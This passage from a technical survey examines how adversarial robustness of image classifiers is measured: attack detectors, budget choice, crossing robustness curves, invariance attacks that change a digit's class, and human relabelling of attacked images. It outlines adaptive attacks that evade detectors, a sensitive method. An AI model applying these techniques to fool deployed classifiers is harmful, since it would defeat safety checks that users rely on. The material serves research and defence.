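AutoAttack fooled an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on every image, but the random forest detector caught every attacked image, so success under detection was 0%. DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, also fooled the network every time, but the detector missed 53% of its images and was little better than guessing.

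The paper also reports that AutoAttack becomes easier to detect as image resolution rises. This table covers detectors that examine only the image. The last column is calculated from the published scores, which imply equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Images | Detector | Attacked images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 x 32 | logistic regression | 7.0% | 9.7% |
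| CIFAR-10, 32 x 32 | random forest | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet, 32 x 32 | logistic regression | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, 32 x 32 | random forest | 11.0% | 34.0% |
| ImageNet, 64 x 64 | logistic regression | 21.3% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet, 64 x 64 | random forest | 4.3% | 39.3% |

Both detectors missed fewer attacked images at 64 x 64, but the random forest also flagged more clean ones. Few services could use a detector that rejects over a third of clean images. Another version that examines the values inside the attacked network was nearly perfect on ImageNet at both sizes.

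The main weakness of the argument is that the attacks took no account of the detector. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point to earlier work showing repeatedly that evaluators have to test a detector against an attack aimed at it. Logistic regression on the wave strengths has a gradient, so an attacker who knows the detector can search for a perturbation that fools it and the network together:

maximise loss(f(x + delta), y) - lambda x detector score(x + delta)

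Here lambda sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection, while the budget stays the same. A random forest has no gradient, but the attacker could train a substitute model that has one.

Epsilon is only an upper limit, so the attacker could also make a smaller change. The ordinarily trained network that Risse and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 1% at 4/255. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that works, while AutoAttack can use the full 8/255, so comparing their detection rates partly compares perturbation sizes. The detection paper also tested AutoAttack at other budgets and reports that other attacks still did better. But all its networks had ordinary training, and fooling a robust network takes larger perturbations, which might be easier to detect whichever attack produces them.

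Detection could justify a smaller perturbation budget for a system that runs a detector, provided the detector also works against an attacker who knows about it. This doesn't apply to a leaderboard, which measures the classifier alone.

### What the attack costs

Cost hardly limits someone who edits an image file, because changing a pixel by 16 levels takes no more effort than changing it by 8. It is more useful for records and other objects whose features have a price. The budget is then an amount of money:

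price of feature 1 x change in feature 1 + price of feature 2 x change in feature 2 + ... ≤ expected gain

This is an L_1 budget with a separate price for each feature. Suppose a scammer expects to earn $300 from a phishing site. An older web address costs $200, a better security certificate costs $50, and rewriting the page takes work that they value at $100. They can afford any two of these changes but not all three.

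Yadav and colleagues come closest to this in their tests on tabular data, which use an existing method, the Cost-aware Feasible Attack. It first collects rules that valid records must follow, some of them learned from the data. It then changes each feature according to its type, and a solver checks the record against the rules and helps to repair it. The attack must also keep a cost function below a limit, which they set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.075. They don't convert these limits into money or hours in their description, so the limits don't yet show how much of either an attack would take.

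### When robustness curves cross

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. If one model's curve is above another's everywhere, any budget gives the right ranking. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget. Risse and colleagues found this with five CIFAR-10 networks of the same small design:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
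| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin training with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin training for all norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training was the best of the four defences at a budget of 1/255 but the worst at 8/255, where it trailed the next defence by only 1 percentage point. Papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use budgets in this range, so a researcher could choose one that favours their method without departing from common practice.

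Testing a few more budgets doesn't guarantee that the ranking of classifiers will hold at the budgets in between. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust than the other at every budget on the first list and less robust at every budget on the second. The robustness curves of real classifiers are unlikely to cross that often.

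Changing the norm can also make crossings between two classifiers' robust accuracy curves appear or disappear. For a linear classifier with weights w, the distance from an input to the boundary is its absolute score divided by the dual norm of w. With weights of (6, -3, 2), the dual norm is 11 for L_infinity and 7 for L_2, so robust accuracy at an L_infinity budget of 0.07 equals robust accuracy at an L_2 budget of 0.11. With weights of (7, 0, 0), both dual norms are 7, so robust accuracy is the same at equal budgets. Switching from L_infinity to L_2 therefore stretches the first classifier's curve along the budget axis by a factor of 11/7 and leaves the second's unchanged.

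Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and most showed too little of the curve to reveal a crossing. Twelve reported results for a single perturbation budget, five for a few budgets, and five for a wide range. Only one of the last five covered that range by experiment, without relying on random noise or theory.

A single budget can also distort training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, one margin method produced curves that bent at about 0.1, the budget used in training. Training may have moved the decision boundary just past that threshold, which would give a good score at 0.1 but little protection against slightly larger perturbations.

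### Getting the whole curve from minimum-norm attacks

PGD and AutoAttack give one point on the curve per run, whereas the distances from a minimum-norm attack give the whole curve:

robust accuracy at epsilon = share of images whose distance is greater than epsilon

An image that the model misclassifies without any attack has a distance of 0. Suppose an evaluator runs such an attack on two models with the same ten images and finds these distances, in brightness levels:

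- Model A: 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11
- Model B: 0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 12, 14, 16, 20, 24

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 90% | 80% |
| 4/255 | 90% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 90% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 20% |

At 8/255 model A looks far better, and nothing in that one figure warns the reader that it fails completely at 12/255.

Like any robust accuracy measured with an attack, the curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. *Adversarial Frontiers* tightens it by running several minimum-norm attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image. It selected the attacks on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others. With up to 12,000 passes through the model per image, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 at the usual L_2 budgets. At the usual L_infinity budgets, it matched or beat AutoAttack on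 only 5 but was 0.2 points weaker on average, which is a small loss given that it also measures robust accuracy at all other budgets.

Model rankings changed considerably along these curves. As the L_2 budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under L_infinity. But only one pair of models changed order beyond the usual L_infinity budgets, so most of the L_infinity changes probably happened at smaller budgets.

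One of the L_2 crossings involves the CIFAR-10 model that Maini and colleagues trained for several norms. At the usual budget of 0.5, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 58.9%, compared with 71.1% for a newer model trained for L_infinity. At larger budgets, it overtook the newer model.

*Adversarial Frontiers* proposes a score that doesn't depend on a single budget. The score is the area under a model's robustness curve divided by the area for an imaginary model that matches the best model in the comparison on each image. This area equals the average distance, which is 8.6 levels for model A and 9.8 for model B. Taking the larger of the two distances for each image gives an average of 12.2, so model A scores 70% and model B scores 80%.

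But an evaluator with good reason to care about 8/255 should prefer model A. The score weights every budget equally up to the point where the imaginary model fails on every image, and some of those budgets may be large enough to change what the image shows. The paper advises readers to consider which part of the curve matters for their use.

### Checking the far end of the curve

Very large budgets are useful even when no attacker would need them, because they can expose a weak attack. With an L_infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey image. The model gives that image one label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack has failed to find perturbations that exist.

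Yadav and colleagues found this kind of failure in a family of models that approximate a kernel machine with random features. Some of these models kept high accuracy under white-box attacks even at very large budgets, but a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs reduced their accuracy substantially.

Their most striking result needs the same check. On KMNIST at 40/255, a kernel machine without adversarial training kept 73.4% accuracy, while an adversarially trained convolutional network fell to 28.0%. The network's training budget was only 16/255, which partly explains its low score. The black-box results showed no sign that the white-box attacks had failed on the kernel machine. But the white-box attacks all used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a model's scores are far apart, and the budgets stopped at 55/255. Running the full AutoAttack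 and extending the accuracy curve to a budget of 0.5 would make the result more convincing.

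## Checking that the perturbed input keeps its label

Evaluators take the label of the original image and apply it to every image in the L_p ball. Suppose the ball around a photograph of a horse also contains an image that clearly shows a dog. A classifier that is always right will answer "dog" for that image, and the evaluator will count the answer as a successful attack. If v is the share of test images whose ball contains a clear image of another class, then:

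robust accuracy of a perfect classifier = 1 - v

A model can score higher than the fraction of perturbed images that keep their label only by assigning the old label to some images that now show something else. This problem is separate from labels that were wrong before the attack, because here the perturbation makes a correct label wrong.

### Turning one digit into another

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) applied an invariance attack to MNIST digits, changing what the image shows while the model's answer stays the same. Ordinary robust accuracy counts that unchanged answer as a success for the model.

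The attack doesn't need access to a model. It takes a test digit, such as an 8, and compares it with training images of other digits, which it rotates by up to 20 degrees, shifts by up to 6 pixels, skews and resizes. It then picks the closest match, perhaps a 3. The next step depends on the norm:

- For L_0, the attack groups the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 into clusters and tries changing each combination of clusters. An image-generating network helps to pick the most convincing result. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.
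- For L_infinity, the attack moves every pixel towards the matching image by up to the budget. It uses target digits that resemble the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1.

Forty people then classified the digits, half of which were unmodified. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) added a larger perturbation budget and some digits that one of them had altered by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

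| Attack | Images to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L_0, automatic | 55% |
| L_infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L_infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L_infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L_infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The automatic figures depend on how many people have to agree. If at least 70% must choose the same new digit, Jacobsen and colleagues report 48% for L_0 and 14% for L_infinity 0.3. (The 2020 paper gives 55% for L_0 under this stricter rule too, but its counts then add up to 107 images out of 100.)

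The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 passed the class-separation test in the previous section, yet it lets an attacker change the digit in a substantial minority of images. A classifier that always gave the most common human answer would have a robust accuracy of at most 79% on the automatically generated examples. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues scored 89.3%. Under the stricter rule the maximum is 86%, and with only 100 images its difference from 89.3% could be due to chance.

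The result at 0.4 is much clearer. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model certified as robust on 87% of the MNIST test set at that budget. On the 100 automatic examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The certificates are mathematically correct, but the model's answer should have changed on most of the handmade images.

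### Robust models and invariance attacks

Tramèr and colleagues also checked how often various models gave the new label to the images that people had relabelled:

| Training | L_0 | L_infinity 0.3 | L_infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial, L_infinity 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial, L_2 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

They conclude that training a model to ignore small perturbations also makes it ignore changes that matter. The table alone is weak support for this, because its middle column covers only about 21 images and the undefended network in the 2019 paper did much worse, with 54% on the L_0 images and 0% at L_infinity 0.3. A better test used models trained with perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.4. Models trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even training with budgets below 0.1 made them worse than an undefended model.

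A model can learn this behaviour because MNIST digits are so uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, though it is a poor clue in handwriting generally. The clue survives perturbations of 0.4, so a model that relies on it can do well under PGD but fail to notice when missing strokes have turned an 8 into a 3. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the models agree more with human labels, though models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended model.

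It isn't clear how far this extends beyond MNIST. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that leave a model's answer unchanged, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to them.

### Relabelling a model's failures on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 fooled people on CIFAR-10, but that is about three times the usual budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the usual budget in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best model had 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

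Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of all 2,629 images. They chose from the ten CIFAR-10 classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the originals. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

By this rule 727 images were invalid. About 284 of them (39%) were "deceptive", meaning that most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model. The others were too unclear to show any class. Removing all 727 from the test set raises the model's score:

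7,371 / (10,000 - 727) = 79.49%

The average person gave the original label to about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed people would also be right on the 7,371 images the model had classified correctly, which gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46%.

### The predicted plateau near 90%

This estimate is close to a limit that the same study predicted in a different way. Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula to the results:

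loss = A / N^alpha + B / D^beta + E

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. For artificial images as good as real ones, the fitted E was 0.48. A second formula converts loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 - 0.7496 x loss

With a loss of 0.48, accuracy levels off at 89.8%. The formula also implies that matching the human estimate would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as were used to train the best model.

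Bartoldson and colleagues see the two figures as evidence that perfect robustness is impossible at 8/255 because the attack produces invalid images. But the figures agree less closely than they appear to, since an alternative version of the formula gives an E of 0.52 and a plateau of 86.8%. These plateaus are for a PGD attack that tends to leave accuracy about a point higher than AutoAttack does, so the equivalent range under AutoAttack is about 86% to 89%. Both plateaus are also extrapolated far beyond the accuracy of any model they trained.

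### What the human estimate leaves out

The plateau describes models under attacks aimed at them, while the people saw images designed to fool a network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the human figure doesn't measure how well people would do under direct attack. People would presumably do worse. Also, no one checked whether people classify the other 7,371 images correctly. Both points suggest that 90.46% overestimates human robustness.

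It also exaggerates the damage done by the attack, because some of the images were difficult from the start. The model's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so 632 of its 2,629 failures were errors before any attack. The people's average score on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the originals. If that means percentage points, they classified about 89% of the originals correctly:

| Version of the 2,629 images | Average person correct | Estimate for all 10,000 images |
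|---|---|---|
| Original | about 89% | about 97% |
| Attacked | 64% | 90.46% |

The average person made roughly 950 errors on attacked images, of which about 300 would therefore have been expected without an attack. The rule for validity doesn't take into account people's answers on the originals, so some of the 727 invalid images may have been unrecognisable before the attack. Still, each person's score dropped by at least 21%, which is strong evidence that the attack makes many images harder to recognise.

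Three raters is a small sample, and these three knew they were looking at attacked images. They may have recognised the typical traces of an attack more easily than other people would, or second-guessed an obvious answer.

The raters saw only images that had fooled one model, so we can't tell from the study how many of the other 7,371 images an attacker could turn into another class. Not every invalid image lowers a perfect classifier's score, since an unclear image has no right answer. If the raters were right about the 284 deceptive images, a perfect classifier would score at most about 97%. The true maximum could be well below that, but this study doesn't establish that it is 90%.

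### Attacked images that mislead people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed attacked ImageNet photographs to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each. The perturbations were as large as 32/255, and the attack targeted ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates blurring in the eye. The participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the attacked photographs than on unattacked ones or ones with the same perturbation added upside down. The upside-down perturbation contains as much noise, so noise alone doesn't explain the errors.

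*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reported a drop in accuracy of about 10%. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found a similar effect when people viewed images briefly. But people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class in the photographs that Elsayed and colleagues used, so those labels remained valid.

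Whether people still see the original label depends heavily on the network used to design the perturbation. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), 119 people classified photographs of animals into nine groups after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. Perturbations designed on an ordinary network hardly affected their answers. When the perturbations were designed on an adversarially trained network with an L_2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

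An L_2 budget of 30 is much larger than the usual ImageNet limit. Spread evenly over a 224 x 224 image, it changes every pixel value by about 20 levels, compared with 4 under L_infinity 4/255. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ImageNet's usual budget produces invalid images, but it does suggest that they become more common as models become more robust, because fooling a robust model takes changes that can also make people see another class. The 727 invalid images came from an unusually robust model, and an ordinary network's failures would probably include far fewer.

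Adversarial training may also produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks partly like a dog after a typical training attack, although it keeps the label "horse" during training.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture audience that saw two CIFAR-100 images attacked at 8/255. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose the same labels as the fooled model, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. Fort suggests that such cases may not be failures of robustness. But two images are only an illustration, and the short list may have encouraged those answers.

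Robust models don't reliably make the same mistakes as people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 images, each of which a pair of robust ImageNet models classified differently. Sixty people then chose between the two models' answers. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be half because every human answer matched exactly one model in the pair. A more informative result is that 17 other robust models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This is a reason not to use a robust model in place of human raters, but it doesn't show how common invalid examples are among L_p perturbations, because these images weren't made that way.

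No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the CIFAR-10 relabelling with more people. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked people whether images had been perturbed, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, which tests whether they can see the perturbation, not whether the image keeps its class. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had six people check images from an attack that covers photographs with geometric patterns. They were right over 93% of the time, but the attack has no L_p limit.

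### Removing or rescoring invalid images

The counts from Bartoldson and colleagues give very different scores for the same model, depending on how an evaluator treats its failures:

| Treatment of the 2,629 failures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 73.71% |
| Count the 284 deceptive images as correct | 76.6% |
| Remove the 727 invalid images | 79.49% |
| Remove every image that GPT-4 mislabelled | 86.4% |

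Removing invalid images is simple, but reviewing only a model's failures to find them gives a biased sample, as it does when looking for label errors. Such a review misses the images that an invariance attack would find.

Removing the listed images also favours the model that was used to choose them. Suppose a second model has the same robust accuracy of 73.71% but correctly classifies 227 of the 727 removed images under attack. Its score becomes 7,144/9,273 = 77.0%, while the first model's becomes 79.5%. It would be fairer to review attacked images from both models and remove the same originals for both.

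Counting a deceptive image as correct gives the model credit for recognising what the image now shows. But as with any corrected label, the evaluator would have to run the attack again before giving that credit, because another image in the same ball might still fool the model.

### Changing the budget or the attack

A smaller budget makes invalid images rarer without any relabelling, but it also excludes larger changes that would leave some images' labels intact, so the model looks more robust than it is. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single budget avoids both problems. In one ImageNet example, a perturbation with an L_2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible, so any budget that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

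Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, and they doubt that one budget can suit a whole dataset. An evaluator could instead give each image its own budget, just below the smallest perturbation that changes its class for people. But nobody can search the whole ball by hand, so the smallest change found will often be larger than the smallest that exists. These budgets would therefore still allow some images whose label has changed, and a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on them. Ambiguous images would get budgets near zero, so a model could count as robust on them while resisting only tiny perturbations.

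Bartoldson and colleagues recommend the most direct remedy, an attack that must preserve the class. But such an attack needs some way to recognise the class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance under which images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes would solve the classification task. One could then classify a new image perfectly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

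An attack could use another model to check that each perturbed image keeps its label. If this checker rejects valid images, the attack becomes too weak and the robustness score too high. GPT-4 would be a strict checker, since it recognised the original class in only 44% of the attacked images, compared with 64% for the average person. If the checker accepts invalid images, even a perfect classifier is marked wrong on them, and the attack's search may find exactly those images. Restricting the attack to changes that people have already checked, such as the geometric patterns, removes the need for a checker but leaves out every other kind of change.

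For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the evaluator should keep the ordinary score as the main result, because other researchers can reproduce it, and separately estimate how often perturbed images lose their labels. The evaluator should first check that each perturbation is within the budget. Fort found that one published attack started each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so perturbations could reach 160/255 over 20 rounds. People outside the research team can then classify a random sample of attacked images, including some that the model got right, mixed with originals and with images whose perturbations were flipped upside down. An attacked image counts as invalid only if people recognised its original version. The sample should come from attacks on the model under test, since attacks on a more robust model are likely to produce more invalid images.

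## Accounting for the number of input dimensions

A 224 x 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. With the same L_2 budget for both datasets, an attacker who alters every value has to make smaller changes to each one on ImageNet. With the same L_infinity budget, the attacker can make a much larger total change on ImageNet. The choice of norm can therefore affect whether larger images seem easier or harder to attack.

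### Converting a budget to another image size

An attacker who changes each of d values by the same amount c makes a perturbation with an L_p norm of:

c x d^(1/p)

The L_infinity norm is c at any image size, but the L_2 norm grows with √d and the L_1 norm with d. For the customary L_infinity budgets, the largest possible perturbations are:

| Dataset and L_infinity budget | d | √d | Largest L_2 norm | Largest L_1 norm |
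|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 784 | 28 | 8.4 | 235 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 150,528 | 388 | 6.09 | 2,361 |

The CIFAR-10 attacker has twice the ImageNet attacker's L_infinity budget but can make less than a third of the change in L_2. To keep the change per value constant, the evaluator can convert a budget like this:

new budget = old budget x (new d / old d)^(1/p)

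CIFAR-10's L_2 budget of 0.5 becomes 0.5 x √49 = 3.5 on a 224 x 224 image, and its L_1 budget of 12 becomes 588. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that this conversion also preserves the average ratio of the image's L_2 norm to the perturbation's. They suggest it might keep the perturbation equally visible too, but they didn't test this on people.

Scaling the perturbation budget with the number of input dimensions makes sense for noise spread over a picture. The equivalent for a sticker is to fix the percentage of the picture it covers. One percent is about 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 502 at 224 x 224. Scaling makes less sense for a loan application, because adding columns to the record doesn't give the applicant more money to spend on changing it. A budget in money should therefore stay the same.

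### One neuron with many inputs

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that standard neural networks become more vulnerable as images grow because of how developers set the initial weights. Their simplest example is a single neuron that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

output = w_1 x x_1 + w_2 x x_2 + ... + w_d x x_d

Before training, developers usually choose the weights at random with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. This stops the output from growing with d, and it makes a typical weight about 1/√d. By the dual-norm formula, an L_infinity attacker can raise the output by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum has d terms of about 1/√d each, so it grows like √d.

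If the weights follow a normal distribution, the rise is about 0.8 x epsilon x √d. With a budget of 8/255, that gives:

| d | Rise in output under attack | Typical change from random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 3,072 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| 150,528 | 9.7 | 0.03 |

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the neuron's normal output is typically no larger than 1, so on a large image the attack can change it by much more than that. Random noise hardly affects the output because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to d, but they hadn't allowed for weights getting smaller as d increases.

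The growth depends on the budget. An L_2 attacker raises the output by epsilon times the L_2 norm of the weights, which is about 1 at any size:

| Budget as the image grows | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|
| Fixed L_infinity | grows like √d |
| Fixed L_2 | stays about the same |
| Fixed L_1 | shrinks roughly like 1/√d |
| Any of the three, converted to keep the change per value constant | grows roughly like √d |

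Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend this result to deep networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, and find that the arrangement of the layers makes almost no difference. Their proof assumes random, independent weights, so it applies only before training. It also excludes the widely used ResNets and other networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

### Enlarging CIFAR-10 images

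To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256. They did this by copying each pixel, so the largest images have 64 times as many values but no new information. They trained a separate network for each image size and each strength of adversarial training, all with the same number of parameters.

With ordinary training, the L_1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, as predicted, and the networks became more vulnerable, though clean accuracy was the same at every image size. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth until it disappeared, at about the point where clean accuracy started to fall. After adversarial training, the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was the same at every size, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

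A classifier can average each block of copied pixels and pass the resulting small image to a CIFAR-10 network. As in the resizing example with blocks of four pixels, the attacker needs the same L_infinity budget as on the small image. In L_2, they need a perturbation eight times as large on the 256×256 image. Enlarging an image therefore can't make robust classification impossible, so the vulnerability in this experiment must come from the networks and their training.

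The attacker in this test could change each pixel by only 0.08% of its range, which is about a fifth of a brightness level and a fortieth of the usual 8/255 budget. Saving the attacked image as an ordinary file would round the whole perturbation away. The experiment is good evidence of how gradients scale, but it doesn't measure robustness at 8/255.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 groups and shrank the 256-pixel photographs instead of enlarging small ones. Vulnerability again increased with image size. But the extra detail in the original photographs gave adversarially trained networks a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than they had on the shrunken ones.

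### Weight decay and batch normalisation

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, found a cheaper way to stop the growth. They enlarged MNIST from 28 pixels a side to 56, 84 and 112, and trained a model with a single layer. Some versions used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, with a stronger penalty for larger images. The table gives accuracy under FGSM, calculated from their published ratios:

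| Pixels per side | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 54% | – |
| 56 | 18% | 53% |
| 84 | 5% | 52% |
| 112 | about 5% | 54% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% throughout. Galloway and colleagues explain the improvement by the way weight decay rescales the loss.

Another possible explanation is that training preserves the random initial differences between the weights on copies of the same pixel. The copies have the same value in every training image, so training changes their weights by the same amount. An attacker can change the copies separately and exploit the differences between their weights. Weight decay gradually removes these differences by shrinking every weight slightly at each step.

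Galloway and colleagues also tested batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside the network using the mean and variance of each batch of training images. The networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used it, and Galloway and colleagues suspected that it had kept the effects of the initial weights alive during training. They trained networks with two hidden layers, with and without it, and measured accuracy under a multi-step L_infinity attack:

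| Pixels per side | Neither technique | Batch normalisation only | Weight decay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | – | – |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Batch normalisation lowered accuracy under attack by more than 20 points in every comparison. It can't be the only reason networks became more vulnerable on larger images, since networks without it did too unless they had weight decay. Weight decay stopped vulnerability from growing between 56 and 84 pixels, but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

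Galloway and colleagues conclude that vulnerability has no inherent relationship with input dimension. Their results support this for enlarged digits, where a network can safely treat copied pixels as one. But the extra pixels in real high-resolution photographs contain new detail, and a network that ignores it may lose accuracy. The attack was also fairly weak. Its budget of 0.1 applied to rescaled pixels, equivalent to about 0.03 on the usual scale, and its 100 steps of 0.001 could only just reach that limit.

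### Attacks on part of the input

Sometimes an attacker controls only some of the input, such as one of a vehicle's several sensors. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but let it change only a random selection of the values. They found that the success rate depended almost entirely on one number:

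effective budget = epsilon x (share of values the attacker can change)^(1/q)

Here 1/p + 1/q = 1, as in the dual-norm formula, so q is 1 for L_infinity and 2 for L_2. An attacker limited to a random subset of the values can match an unrestricted one by using a larger budget:

| Share of values under the attacker's control | L_infinity budget needed | L_2 budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times as large | 2 times as large |
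| 10% | 10 times as large | 3.2 times as large |
| 1% | 100 times as large | 10 times as large |

The rule follows from treating the classifier as linear. The attacker's L_infinity step then moves the score by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights on the inputs they can change, and a random tenth of the weights has about a tenth of the total. Real networks follow the rule so closely that they seem to behave almost linearly near each image. The rule is less reliable for L_1, where a single large weight matters most, and it must fail when the required change exceeds the pixel range.

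Godfrey and colleagues found that attack success dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the input values, so protecting half the input does little. They selected those values at random, and an attacker who can choose which values to change should do better.

PGD also needed adjusting, because some standard step sizes left the perturbation well short of its budget. For L_2, the step size was 2 x epsilon/√T, where T is the number of steps. An evaluator who changes the number of dimensions should check how much of the budget the attack uses, because a badly tuned attack may make a model look robust when it isn't.

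### When geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable

Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces rather than to the network. They argue that if a class takes up a reasonable share of all possible inputs, most of its members are close to the edge of whatever region a classifier assigns to it.

In the average-pixel dataset of Ding and colleagues, the class depends on the average of d random pixels. The sum of the pixels typically differs from its value at the boundary by about √(d/12). Moving every pixel equally shifts the sum by √d times the L_2 norm of the perturbation, so the typical L_2 distance to the boundary is √(1/12), or about 0.29, at any d. The longest possible distance between two images is √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. As d grows, the boundary therefore becomes very close compared with the size of the space.

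Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version of this for every possible classifier. Their theorem covers any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space of images. Let U be the highest probability density of that class, where an even spread over the whole space has a density of 1. A random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L_2 distance of epsilon, with a probability of at least:

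1 - U x exp(-pi x epsilon²) / (2 x pi x epsilon)

The published theorem has 2 x pi in the exponent, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected using the theorem's proof. If ten classes each fill a tenth of the space evenly, U is 10, and an attacker with an L_2 budget of 1 succeeds on at least 93% of images, however good the classifier is. That budget changes each value by less than one brightness level when spread evenly over a 224 x 224 image.

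The theorem is much weaker for L_infinity. The formula is the same, but at a perturbation size of 8/255 the result is below -4, so the theorem gives no information about the usual CIFAR-10 setting.

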